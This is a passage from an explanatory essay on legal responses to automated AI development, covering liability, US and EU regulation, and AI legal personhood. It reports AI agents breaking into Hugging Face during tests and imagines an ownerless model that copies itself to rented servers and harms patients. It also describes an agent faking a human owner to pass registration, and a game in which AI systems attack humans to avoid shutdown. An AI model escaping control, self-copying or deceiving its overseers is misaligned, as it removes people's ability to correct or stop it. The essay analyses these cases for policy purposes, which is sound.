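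Strict liability has a particular advantage for automated development, where the most important decisions are how many successors to build, how quickly, and how much of the work to leave to earlier models. A court can more easily judge whether a company skipped a particular test than whether it should have built four generations of models in a year or two. Under strict liability, the company makes that judgment with its own money at stake. It may misjudge the risk, but it knows more about it than a jury would.

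The argument does assume that K is not judgment-proof and expects victims to trace the harm to its model.

### Weil's punitive damages for catastrophic risk

Ordinary strict liability works worst for the largest harms. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than all its assets, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no court left to order payment. Weil argues in an essay for the magazine Noema that the law has to charge developers for creating the risk of such disasters, because it can't make them pay for the outcome.

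Weil would have courts impose such a charge after near misses. He imagines an AI system that does limited harm while working for a drug company but might have done far more if it had waited. Compensatory damages would cover the victims' losses but not the greater danger the incident revealed. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. American law normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil would drop that requirement.

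Suppose that deploying a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. The expected loss is $5 billion. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a warning incident that does $100 million of harm, and that no other occasion exists on which a court could charge the developer for the larger risk. In 99 cases out of 100 there is no incident and the developer pays nothing, so the award in the remaining case has to be 100 times the expected loss:

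$5 billion ÷ 0.01 = $500 billion.

Few if any developers could pay that. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that legislatures require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, and that part of the punitive damages go into an AI safety fund.

The award also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. At 1 in 100,000, the right figure is $50 billion, and at 1 in 1,000, it is $5 trillion. In a post for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Weil argues that liability works without prior agreement on how large the risks are, because it assigns responsibility after the event. That is true of compensation, since a court can count the injured, but much less true of his punitive damages, because a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen.

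Weil also acknowledges that companies might prevent the warning incidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe, for instance by training a model to avoid small, visible violations. He would therefore make the award depend heavily on how much reducing the first risk also reduces the second. Suppose the most cost-effective precaution halves the chance of the warning incident but lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 10%. The second reduction is a fifth of the first, and a court that scaled the award in proportion would set it at $100 billion. Weil concedes too that his approach deters only large disasters that tend to come with smaller, more likely ones. If an AI system behaved perfectly until it could do enormous damage, a court would have no earlier incident for which to award damages.

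Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating and publishing dangers applies especially here, because a developer could be ordered to pay $500 billion for an incident it discovered itself.

American courts couldn't make such an award under current constitutional law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation. It added that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. Weil's award would be 5,000 times the compensation. At nine to one, the court could add at most $900 million to the $100 million in compensation. With a 1% chance of paying that $900 million, the developer would face an expected cost of $9 million for a $5 billion risk.

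Higher ratios have a precedent in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim much more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and that any potential harm the jury considers must be harm to the claimant. Nearly all the victims of the catastrophe Weil describes would be outside the lawsuit. A state could avoid this problem by taxing the training run $5 billion in advance, but officials would then have to estimate the disputed probability before anything had gone wrong.

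### The proposals in the United States

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that took nearly the opposite approach, while Anthropic backed a rival bill. Under SB 3444, frontier developers would not be liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing at least $1 billion of damage, according to Fortune (2026). The protection would apply only if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore escape liability for harm on roughly the scale at which the Future of Life Institute would hold even careful developers liable.

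After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested his own liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The framework would cover OpenAI, but if it were limited to such models, it would probably leave out K's records software. Altman also said in October that the world must accept some "bad things" from AI, though not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). His framework would add little to the negligence law that OpenAI already faces unless careful companies also had to pay.

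A bipartisan group of US senators wants makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue agents. Their proposal is broader than Altman's because it also covers users and includes criminal penalties.

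Criminal liability raises the same problem of intent as the federal hacking statute. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes avoiding this problem with strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Criminal punishment without fault is harder to defend than damages without fault, because damages compensate someone, while a conviction condemns a company that may have done everything reasonable.

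Some form of liability has wide political support. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley responded to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption by proposing to "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do", and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees with Hawley but objects that some on the technolibertarian right now use liability as an argument against regulation. Slogans like Hawley's and Bessent's leave open whether a careful company should pay.

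### The dispute over the EU's AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026, Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament called for its return. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger, saying everyone expects the manufacturer to pay if one explodes at home. She wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI as well as finished products.

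These two demands differ more than the debate suggested. The withdrawn directive would have kept the requirement of fault rather than introduce strict liability, but it would have made fault cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. This would have helped K's patients, since the company holds the records, but they would still have lost if K had reviewed Model 2 with reasonable care. Van Sparrentak's comparison with the charger points towards a stricter rule.

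Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a "completely different planet" if they wanted more regulation. She argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that Europe is falling behind American and Chinese developers. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal on other grounds, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He also pointed to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive, which cover some of the same issues.

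The AI Act is a weak answer on compensation. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate it, points out that its fines don't go to victims. The think tank CEPA adds that victims who lack evidence either never bring valid claims or face long fights over disclosure. Kokalari's concern about competitiveness is more serious, but the directive would have imposed no new safety duties on developers. Careful companies' costs would have come mainly from disclosure and litigation.

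The centre-right is also divided. The German conservative Axel Voss led the Parliament's work on the directive and defended it because the member states have 27 different liability laws, according to Agence Europe. In the October debate he proposed an international inspection regime with liability requirements.

### Objections to strict liability

One objection, which follows from the economic argument, is that strict liability can stop developers building systems that would benefit society overall. K's third successor would have earned the company $6 million and created $10 million of expected harm, so strict liability stopped K building it. Suppose it would also have brought $7 million of benefits to people who pay K nothing, perhaps because researchers elsewhere could build on its results. Society would then have been better off with it. Ramakrishnan thinks this matters a great deal for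 general-purpose models, whose benefits spread widely.

Weil replies in a commentary for LawAI that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply falls short here because K pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. A government could provide the missing $7 million as a subsidy instead of letting victims bear the harm, but it would have to know which products deserve the money. Weil also has a narrower rule in mind than his critics sometimes assume. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he is more concerned with harm to third parties than with how companies serve their own customers, for example through AI doctors.

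Misuse by other people is a more difficult problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would pay for the theft, although it had only sold a good tutor. Courts do not treat other sellers this way. A car dealer, for instance, usually has no duty to check whether a customer has a driving licence. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) instead proposes protecting developers from tort claims over customers' misuse if they opt in to certification by private bodies that the government oversees.

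Ramakrishnan's example is a convincing objection to a rule that covers every harm a model helps to cause. It is a weaker objection to a rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which traditionally covers only harm from the danger that made the activity abnormal. It barely applies to Company K's case, where nobody misused anything and the fault came from K's own development process.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, also warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for any harm a hospital software firm causes with its model may prefer to run the hospital software itself, so that it controls the use and keeps the revenue. The Future of Life Institute's bill could strengthen this incentive, because it exempts independent deployers from its strict liability and voids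 contracts that require them to cover the developer's costs. The institute opposes such contracts because it says developers use them to push liability onto smaller firms that cannot test or repair the model.

Letting developers recover part of the cost from a deployer that was at fault would reduce the problem. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Some integration might make patients safer, if the company that understands the model also controls how hospitals use it, but it would leave fewer independent suppliers.

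Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A company that publishes its model's weights can't control the copies or charge for the risk, and may earn nothing from them. Supporters of strict liability can answer that this lack of control is part of the danger, and that a company should consider it before publishing. But open weights also let outside researchers study models and may weaken the hold of a few large companies on the technology. If developers stop publishing, the public loses those benefits, though established companies with closed models might welcome the change.

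The institute's bill tries to limit the burden. A developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from any model derived from it, within five years of release. That would include a successor trained by a stranger in the fourth year. After five years this clause would no longer apply, but the bill's general rule also covers anyone who released weights that enabled the harm, and it has no time limit. A court would have to decide which provision prevails.

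## The view that the law must act before a successor is built

Negligence and strict liability both rely on a lawsuit after someone is harmed. Supporters of a third view want duties that apply earlier, when a company decides whether to let one model build the next and how closely to supervise the work. The law might require the company to test the earlier model, keep records, inform a regulator or wait for permission.

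People can hold this view and still favour liability. The Future of Life Institute wrote the strict liability bill for American states and also wants limits on recursive self-improvement.

### Why damages may come too late

In 1984 the economist Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. He thought regulation works better where the people who cause harm could not pay for it, or where victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is delayed or hard to trace. He thought liability works better where companies understand the risks better than officials do. It is also cheaper to run, since courts deal only with accidents while regulators supervise everyone.

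The comparison is fairly even for K's records software, because the patients know who made it and K may be able to pay $40 million. The comparison favours regulation much more clearly for a successor that could cause a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

The danger can also arise before a company sells a model. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so a rule that applies only at sale would have come too late.

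Loss of control is the hardest problem for liability. A court can order a company to pay or to switch off a model, but the company can't carry out the second order if it has lost control of the model. Only a legal duty that the company had to meet while it was still in control could help.

The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute is "highly uncertain" but believes that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It also found "significant limitations" in current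 safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

That finding supports early action, but it makes a good rule harder to write. If nobody can prove that a powerful successor is safe, a law that requires proof is in effect a ban. Existing laws avoid this problem by mainly requiring developers to provide information.

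### California's SB 53

California's law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, contains this rule.

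Whether the law applies can therefore depend on how a company builds a successor. Suppose K trained Model 1 with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and turned it into Model 2 with another 3 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so Model 2 is a frontier model. Suppose instead that Model 1 designs Model 2 from scratch, generates its training data with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and trains it with 6 × 10²⁵. Because K has not modified an earlier model, California would probably count only the 6 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

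Automated research could widen this gap. If AI systems find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, some dangerous successors will fall below the threshold. The act partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

The duties fall on the person who trained the model or initiated its training. That would be K, even if Model 1 starts the training run by itself. If an ownerless system trained a successor, there would be no such person.

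The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

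These large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

An unreleased successor is therefore covered if it is above the threshold and its developer is large enough. But the more detailed transparency report is due only when the company makes a model available to outsiders, so K would not have to publish one for Model 2.

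The main weakness is that the company decides most of what its framework requires. These duties do not require K to have a human review Model 1's work, and K could truthfully publish a framework in which Model 1 does most of the checking. The state would then know about the danger, or at least have K's summary of it, but would have no clear power to make K stop.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Reports of the Hugging Face breach mention no injuries and no damage near $1 billion, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

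### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, but only after she and legislators agreed to replace most of it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law also omits the bill's requirement for third-party audits and its protections for whistleblowers.

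The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is close to California's law. It has the same computing threshold, treatment of later modifications and definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires summaries of the risks from internal use, so it covers an unreleased successor in much the same way. However, it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so its duties would not apply to Model 2 if K built and used it entirely in California.

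Some of New York's terms are stricter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. A developer can send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months only if the new state office that will enforce the law agrees. A large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file even to develop a frontier model in the state.

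That last rule applies before the model exists, as a licence would, but the statement it requires only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and some people the state can contact. It need not describe the model or how the company will build it. New York would know whom to contact about Model 2 and could seek a fine of up to $3 million for repeated violations, but it could not refuse permission on the grounds that Model 1 was building Model 2 unsupervised.

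### The EU AI Act

The EU's law sorts most AI products into four levels of risk according to their use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview that includes the 2026 amendment, lists AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery as an example of high risk. General-purpose models have separate rules, and the strictest are for models with "systemic risk".

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under one of its recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret EU law, the total also includes the computing power used to generate synthetic training data. In the example where Model 1 generates the data and trains Model 2 from scratch, the European total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ rather than 6 × 10²⁵. The EU's method therefore fits automated development better.

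A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, which can be before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it in 2025 with input from companies and civil society. It is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the duties in another adequate way. The code's safety chapter names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess, and lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that may contribute to such risks. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during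 development, and to send the Commission a safety report by the time they put the model on the market.

It is less clear than in California whether any of this covers an unreleased successor. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If K plans to sell a model in Europe, its risk assessment must cover how K developed that model, but K never planned to sell Model 2.

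K's patients, or the Commission, could still argue that Model 2 is covered. A recital exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but only if those processes "are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and people's rights are unaffected. Model 2 built the product that K sold, so it was arguably essential. K would answer that a recital can't override the exclusion for development work. Unless the Commission adopts the broader reading, Europe's rules will subject Model 3 to close scrutiny and cover Model 2 only through Model 3.

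### What directors must be told

Company law may already require some supervision. Most leading American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed a duty of oversight in *Caremark* (1996). In Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, Eran Kahana argues that this duty requires directors to make sure they are told about self-improving systems.

Directors can breach the duty by utterly failing to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or by consciously ignoring warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit proceed because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety, even though unsafe food was the most important risk the company faced. Kahana thinks control over a self-improving system could be just as central to an AI company.

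He is particularly concerned that each round of self-modification can overwrite the evidence linking a model's behaviour to a decision and a responsible person, leaving managers with nothing to audit and the board uninformed. He recommends logs that nobody can alter and human approval for sensitive changes.

The threshold for liability is high. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning a knowing failure to act rather than carelessness, and must support the allegation with specific facts at the start of the case. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to enter its customers' networks, shareholders sued the directors and lost because they had not alleged such facts. Kahana acknowledges that nobody has yet brought a case applying the duty to recursive self-improvement.

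K's directors would probably avoid liability if they had received regular reports, even reports based on Model 1's account of its own work, because courts defer to any reasonable reporting system. They would be more likely to be liable if they had carried on after an engineer warned them that nobody could reconstruct Model 1's changes. The patients would gain little either way, since damages in these suits normally go to the company.

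### Proposals to go further

Twenty-two leaders and ministers published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control* urges companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore signed it, but nobody from the United States or China did.

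Testing before deployment would not necessarily cover Model 2, which K never deployed outside the company. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response, addresses that gap by urging countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. It also opposes any liability shield for the companies.

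OpenAI wants binding rules too. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). The company asked Congress for testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-deployment evaluations (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It has also backed a measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

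OpenAI's request to California is more relevant to successors. The company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, for example to detect attempts to break into computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against the law a year earlier and that the new rules could burden smaller competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of the proposal, but monitoring during training would have been useful in July whatever OpenAI's motives are now.

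In November six governments and several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to safety standards "across the model lifecycle", under the oversight of national authorities (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). This wording could cover internal use, but the declaration is not law.

Burnham went further in principle on 30 November, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and use for good purposes. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on them during its G20 presidency in 2027. The principle still needs a legal definition. K's staff could have refused to approve Model 2, so K might claim that humans were in control throughout.

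A licence would be the strongest version of these proposals. Under American drug law, a company must submit its plans and wait 30 days before first testing a new drug on people, and the regulator can halt the trial. K might similarly have to describe what Model 1 would do unsupervised and who would check it. But drug regulators have decades of experience with trials, whereas an AI regulator would often have to choose between approving a project on weak evidence and refusing it because nobody has better evidence.

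### Defining automated development

Any limit must define what it limits. Computing power is fairly easy to measure, but it indicates the size of a training run, not how much of the work an AI system did.

Kahana defines recursive self-improvement by its process. A system qualifies if it makes lasting changes to the mechanisms that produce its intelligence, those changes make it better at changing itself again, and humans have only limited control over the loop. This definition describes the danger more closely, but it could also cover a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own code. A law would probably need both tests to avoid covering that company.

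Human review is also easy to fake. Suppose Model 1 makes 4,000 changes a week and K employs 20 reviewers for 40 hours each, which allows 12 minutes per change. K could truthfully report that a person approved every change, although few reviewers would have understood a difficult one in that time. A better rule might require K to show that its reviewers catch faults that testers have planted.

### Checking compliance inside a company

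Current American law relies heavily on what companies write about themselves. Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, and New York dropped its audits. During Burnham's appearance, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Inspectors inside the laboratories would help. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work there, and Brakel reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves proposed on-site inspectors. Inspectors could compare a company's summary with its logs and interview the staff who approved a model. But they would have as much to review as K's reviewers, and if they used K's models to read the logs, they would depend on the systems they were inspecting.

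### Rivals abroad

A country that limits its own companies may let foreign companies overtake them. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, President Trump told the UN in September that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", and the White House is wary of measures that could put American firms at a disadvantage to Asian rivals.

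The strength of this objection depends on how likely a limit is to change who leads. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leading company's automated development carries a 2% risk of catastrophe and that a limit would halve it. If the limit lets a less careful rival take the lead, the risk is 5%. With a probability *q* of that happening, the overall risk under the limit is

(1 − *q*) × 1% + *q* × 5%.

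This is below 2% if *q* is below 25%. Record-keeping and incident reports would hardly slow a company down, so the objection has little force against them. It is much stronger against a long pause that only one country observes. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in ways to verify what computer chips are doing, which could support an agreement between the United States and China.

### The case for resilience

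Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead emphasise societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. They expect AI to be transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change.

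In K's case, resilience might mean that the hospital's dispensing system rejects any dose outside a safe range. That check would protect patients whether the fault came from Model 1, a human engineer or a nurse's typing error. It would work even if the regulator had never heard of Model 2, and it would also protect patients from models built abroad.

But every hospital would have to install such a check, including those that can least afford it, while a test at K might protect them all. A dose limit also works because doctors already know which doses are dangerous. Preparing for a successor whose abilities nobody has measured is harder, which is a reason to want the reports on internal use that California already requires. Governments can collect those reports and strengthen hospitals' defences at the same time. The conflict is over limits and licences, which are justified only if automated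 development could produce harms that downstream defences would not contain.

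## The view that AI systems should bear some duties themselves

A hospital's safeguards can protect patients from a model that nobody controls, but they don't determine who owes compensation when they fail. Some lawyers and philosophers would therefore place part of the responsibility on the AI system itself.

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that the law currently treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible, such as the manufacturer of a car or the owner of a dog.

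### When there is no company to sue

A variation on Company K's case shows the problem. Suppose K never sells Model 3. The model copies itself to rented servers and offers to manage hospital records under a trade name, paying for the servers in cryptocurrency from its fees. K later goes out of business, and nobody operates Model 3 or can switch it off. Model 3 then corrupts the same dosing data, causing the forty patients $40 million of harm, but has only $2 million in its digital wallet.

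The patients could still sue the hospital for giving their records to a supplier it had not checked. But if an ownerless system broke into a stranger's computer, the victim would have no similar organization to sue.

P.A. Lopez runs the AI Rights Institute, which works on legal and economic frameworks for AI accountability. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) points out that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face breach because the agents belonged to OpenAI. He writes that nobody has yet documented a fully ownerless system, though he thinks nothing in current technology prevents one.

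One partial example is Spore.fun, which since 2024 has run AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs and create successors. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) reports that the agents' descendants have come to behave differently from one another. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in a platform's rules can end them. To last, a system would have to earn at least its running costs and create copies faster than people shut them down.

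A system can also become ownerless long after its launch if its owner dies or loses the keys that control it. Hu and Fangting compare such systems to feral animals. The law generally holds owners liable for harm their animals cause, but nobody is liable for harm caused by feral ones.

### The case for duties on AI systems

The argument also applies to AI systems that have owners. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the company can't watch every employee all day, while the employee can prevent the murders simply by not committing them.

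A capable successor could be in a similar position, especially after several generations in which K's staff have read only summaries. Model 3 might catch the corrupted doses by comparing each record with the original, far more cheaply than any human reviewer could. The model would then be what Calabresi calls the cheapest cost avoider.

While K controls the training, though, it can train Model 3 to make that comparison, and holding K liable gives it a reason to do so. The case for a separate duty on the model grows stronger as K loses influence over its successors, and is strongest when K no longer exists.

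### Iterative liability

Eran Kahana, who argues that directors must supervise self-improving systems, proposed a rule of "iterative liability" more than a decade ago in Stanford Law School's *The Case for Robot Personal Liability*. Under this rule, an AI system that builds another would not automatically be liable for what its "progeny" does. The new system would itself be subject to the full range of liability standards, starting with ordinary torts.

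In a 2019 discussion for Stanford Law School, Kahana argued that liability should move away from the original developer over successive generations, without disappearing altogether. His main reason was that the original developer can't foresee what later versions will do. He also thought that holding the developer liable along the whole chain would discourage innovation.

Negligence law already limits liability for remote consequences, and a court might well excuse K for harm caused by a Model 9. Kahana's rule would add a new defendant, but that defendant may own nothing. In the original version of the case, K sold Model 3 and kept the money. Moving liability from K to the model would leave the patients with a claim against software. K could even have Model 1 build an extra generation or two just to make the harm more remote.

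Courts would presumably enforce the rule, as they do other tort rules. The same liability standards would apply to every new version, but it is less clear whether a new version would inherit an earlier version's debts. If it did not, retraining Model 3 would cancel its debts.

### Making an AI system a legal person

A court could collect from Model 3 more easily if the law let the model own property. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. A corporation is a "fictional" person, which the law creates for practical purposes. A human being has a legal identity, which the law recognises rather than creates and which brings basic rights such as the right to life and freedom from slavery. Making Model 3 a fictional person would be enough for K's patients, because a corporation can own money and a court can take it.

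Qu and colleagues describe a limited legal personality for AI systems. Victims could sue the system, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. The law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside for possible claims. Qu and colleagues warn that full personhood could shield the people behind a system, and would therefore still hold liable anyone who materially helps to deploy it or profits from it.

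Courts can sometimes take action against property without making it a legal person. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), the government brought its case against the casks themselves. Courts use this procedure when they hold the goods but can't find or identify the owner. A legislature could let victims proceed against an ownerless system's wallet in the same way, if a court could get control of it. Model 3's patients would then share at most $2 million, or $50,000 each.

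The most detailed proposal is Arbel and colleagues' "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. The owners would give a managing AI system a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything done with that key as an act of the corporation. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other AI systems, for example to spend up to $100. A public registry would let a bank or hospital check these permissions before signing anything. Victims could sue the A-corp and collect from its property, including any computing power it owned.

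This deals well with copying and retraining. If K had put Model 3 in an A-corp, a hundred copies using its key would share one pool of assets, and a retrained version would inherit the debts. Similarly, an ordinary company still owes its creditors after every employee has left.

The ownerless Model 3 could not register, because an A-corp must have a human owner. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant public actions, and require businesses to check their registration. The hospital would then have had to turn Model 3 away. The rule would work by excluding unregistered agents, and it would depend on server rental companies also checking registration.

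A system could also fake an owner. Hu and Fangting test this idea with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. In their last scenario, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the biometric checks and names an heir it invented. The registry then lists a verified owner whom nobody can meet. The scenario is speculative, but corporate registries already have trouble with false owners.

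### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that duties and penalties alone would not deter a highly capable AI system whose goals conflict with human ones. Its owner already has every reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the law allows this, so a threat of punishment adds little. They would therefore give such systems the right, which corporations already have, to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them.

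They explain the idea with a game between humans and AI systems. Each side can attack the other, which for humans includes shutting the system down, or leave it alone. The payoffs are:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, attacking pays more, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

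Enforceable contracts also make trade possible. For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than it could have gained by attacking. The sanction is the loss of property and future trade, and ordinary courts could enforce each small contract.

The numbers are only illustrative, but the result depends heavily on how long both sides expect to keep trading. If there is a probability *p* after each trade that the relationship ends, the expected total is

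3 ÷ *p*.

This exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%. At 0.1%, trade is worth just 3,000, and attacking again has the higher payoff. Salib and Goldstein remark that such discounting would generally just require more trades, but no number of trades is enough when *p* is above 0.06%. This is a problem when a model will have a successor, since a model that its developer will soon replace has little future trade to protect. Passing its property and contracts to the replacement would help only if the old model's goals gave it a reason to care about that.

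Trade doesn't remove the danger of mutual attack either. If one side expects the other to attack, attacking still brings 1,000 and trading brings nothing. Each side therefore has to trust the other to keep trading.

Critics also worry that owning property would help a dangerous system prepare for an attack. Arbel and colleagues reply that the state can watch and seize money held openly, and that other AI systems that profit from trade would have reason to help stop the attacker. This is much less reassuring if the attacker is strong enough to win anyway.

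### Credit records and penalties for descendants

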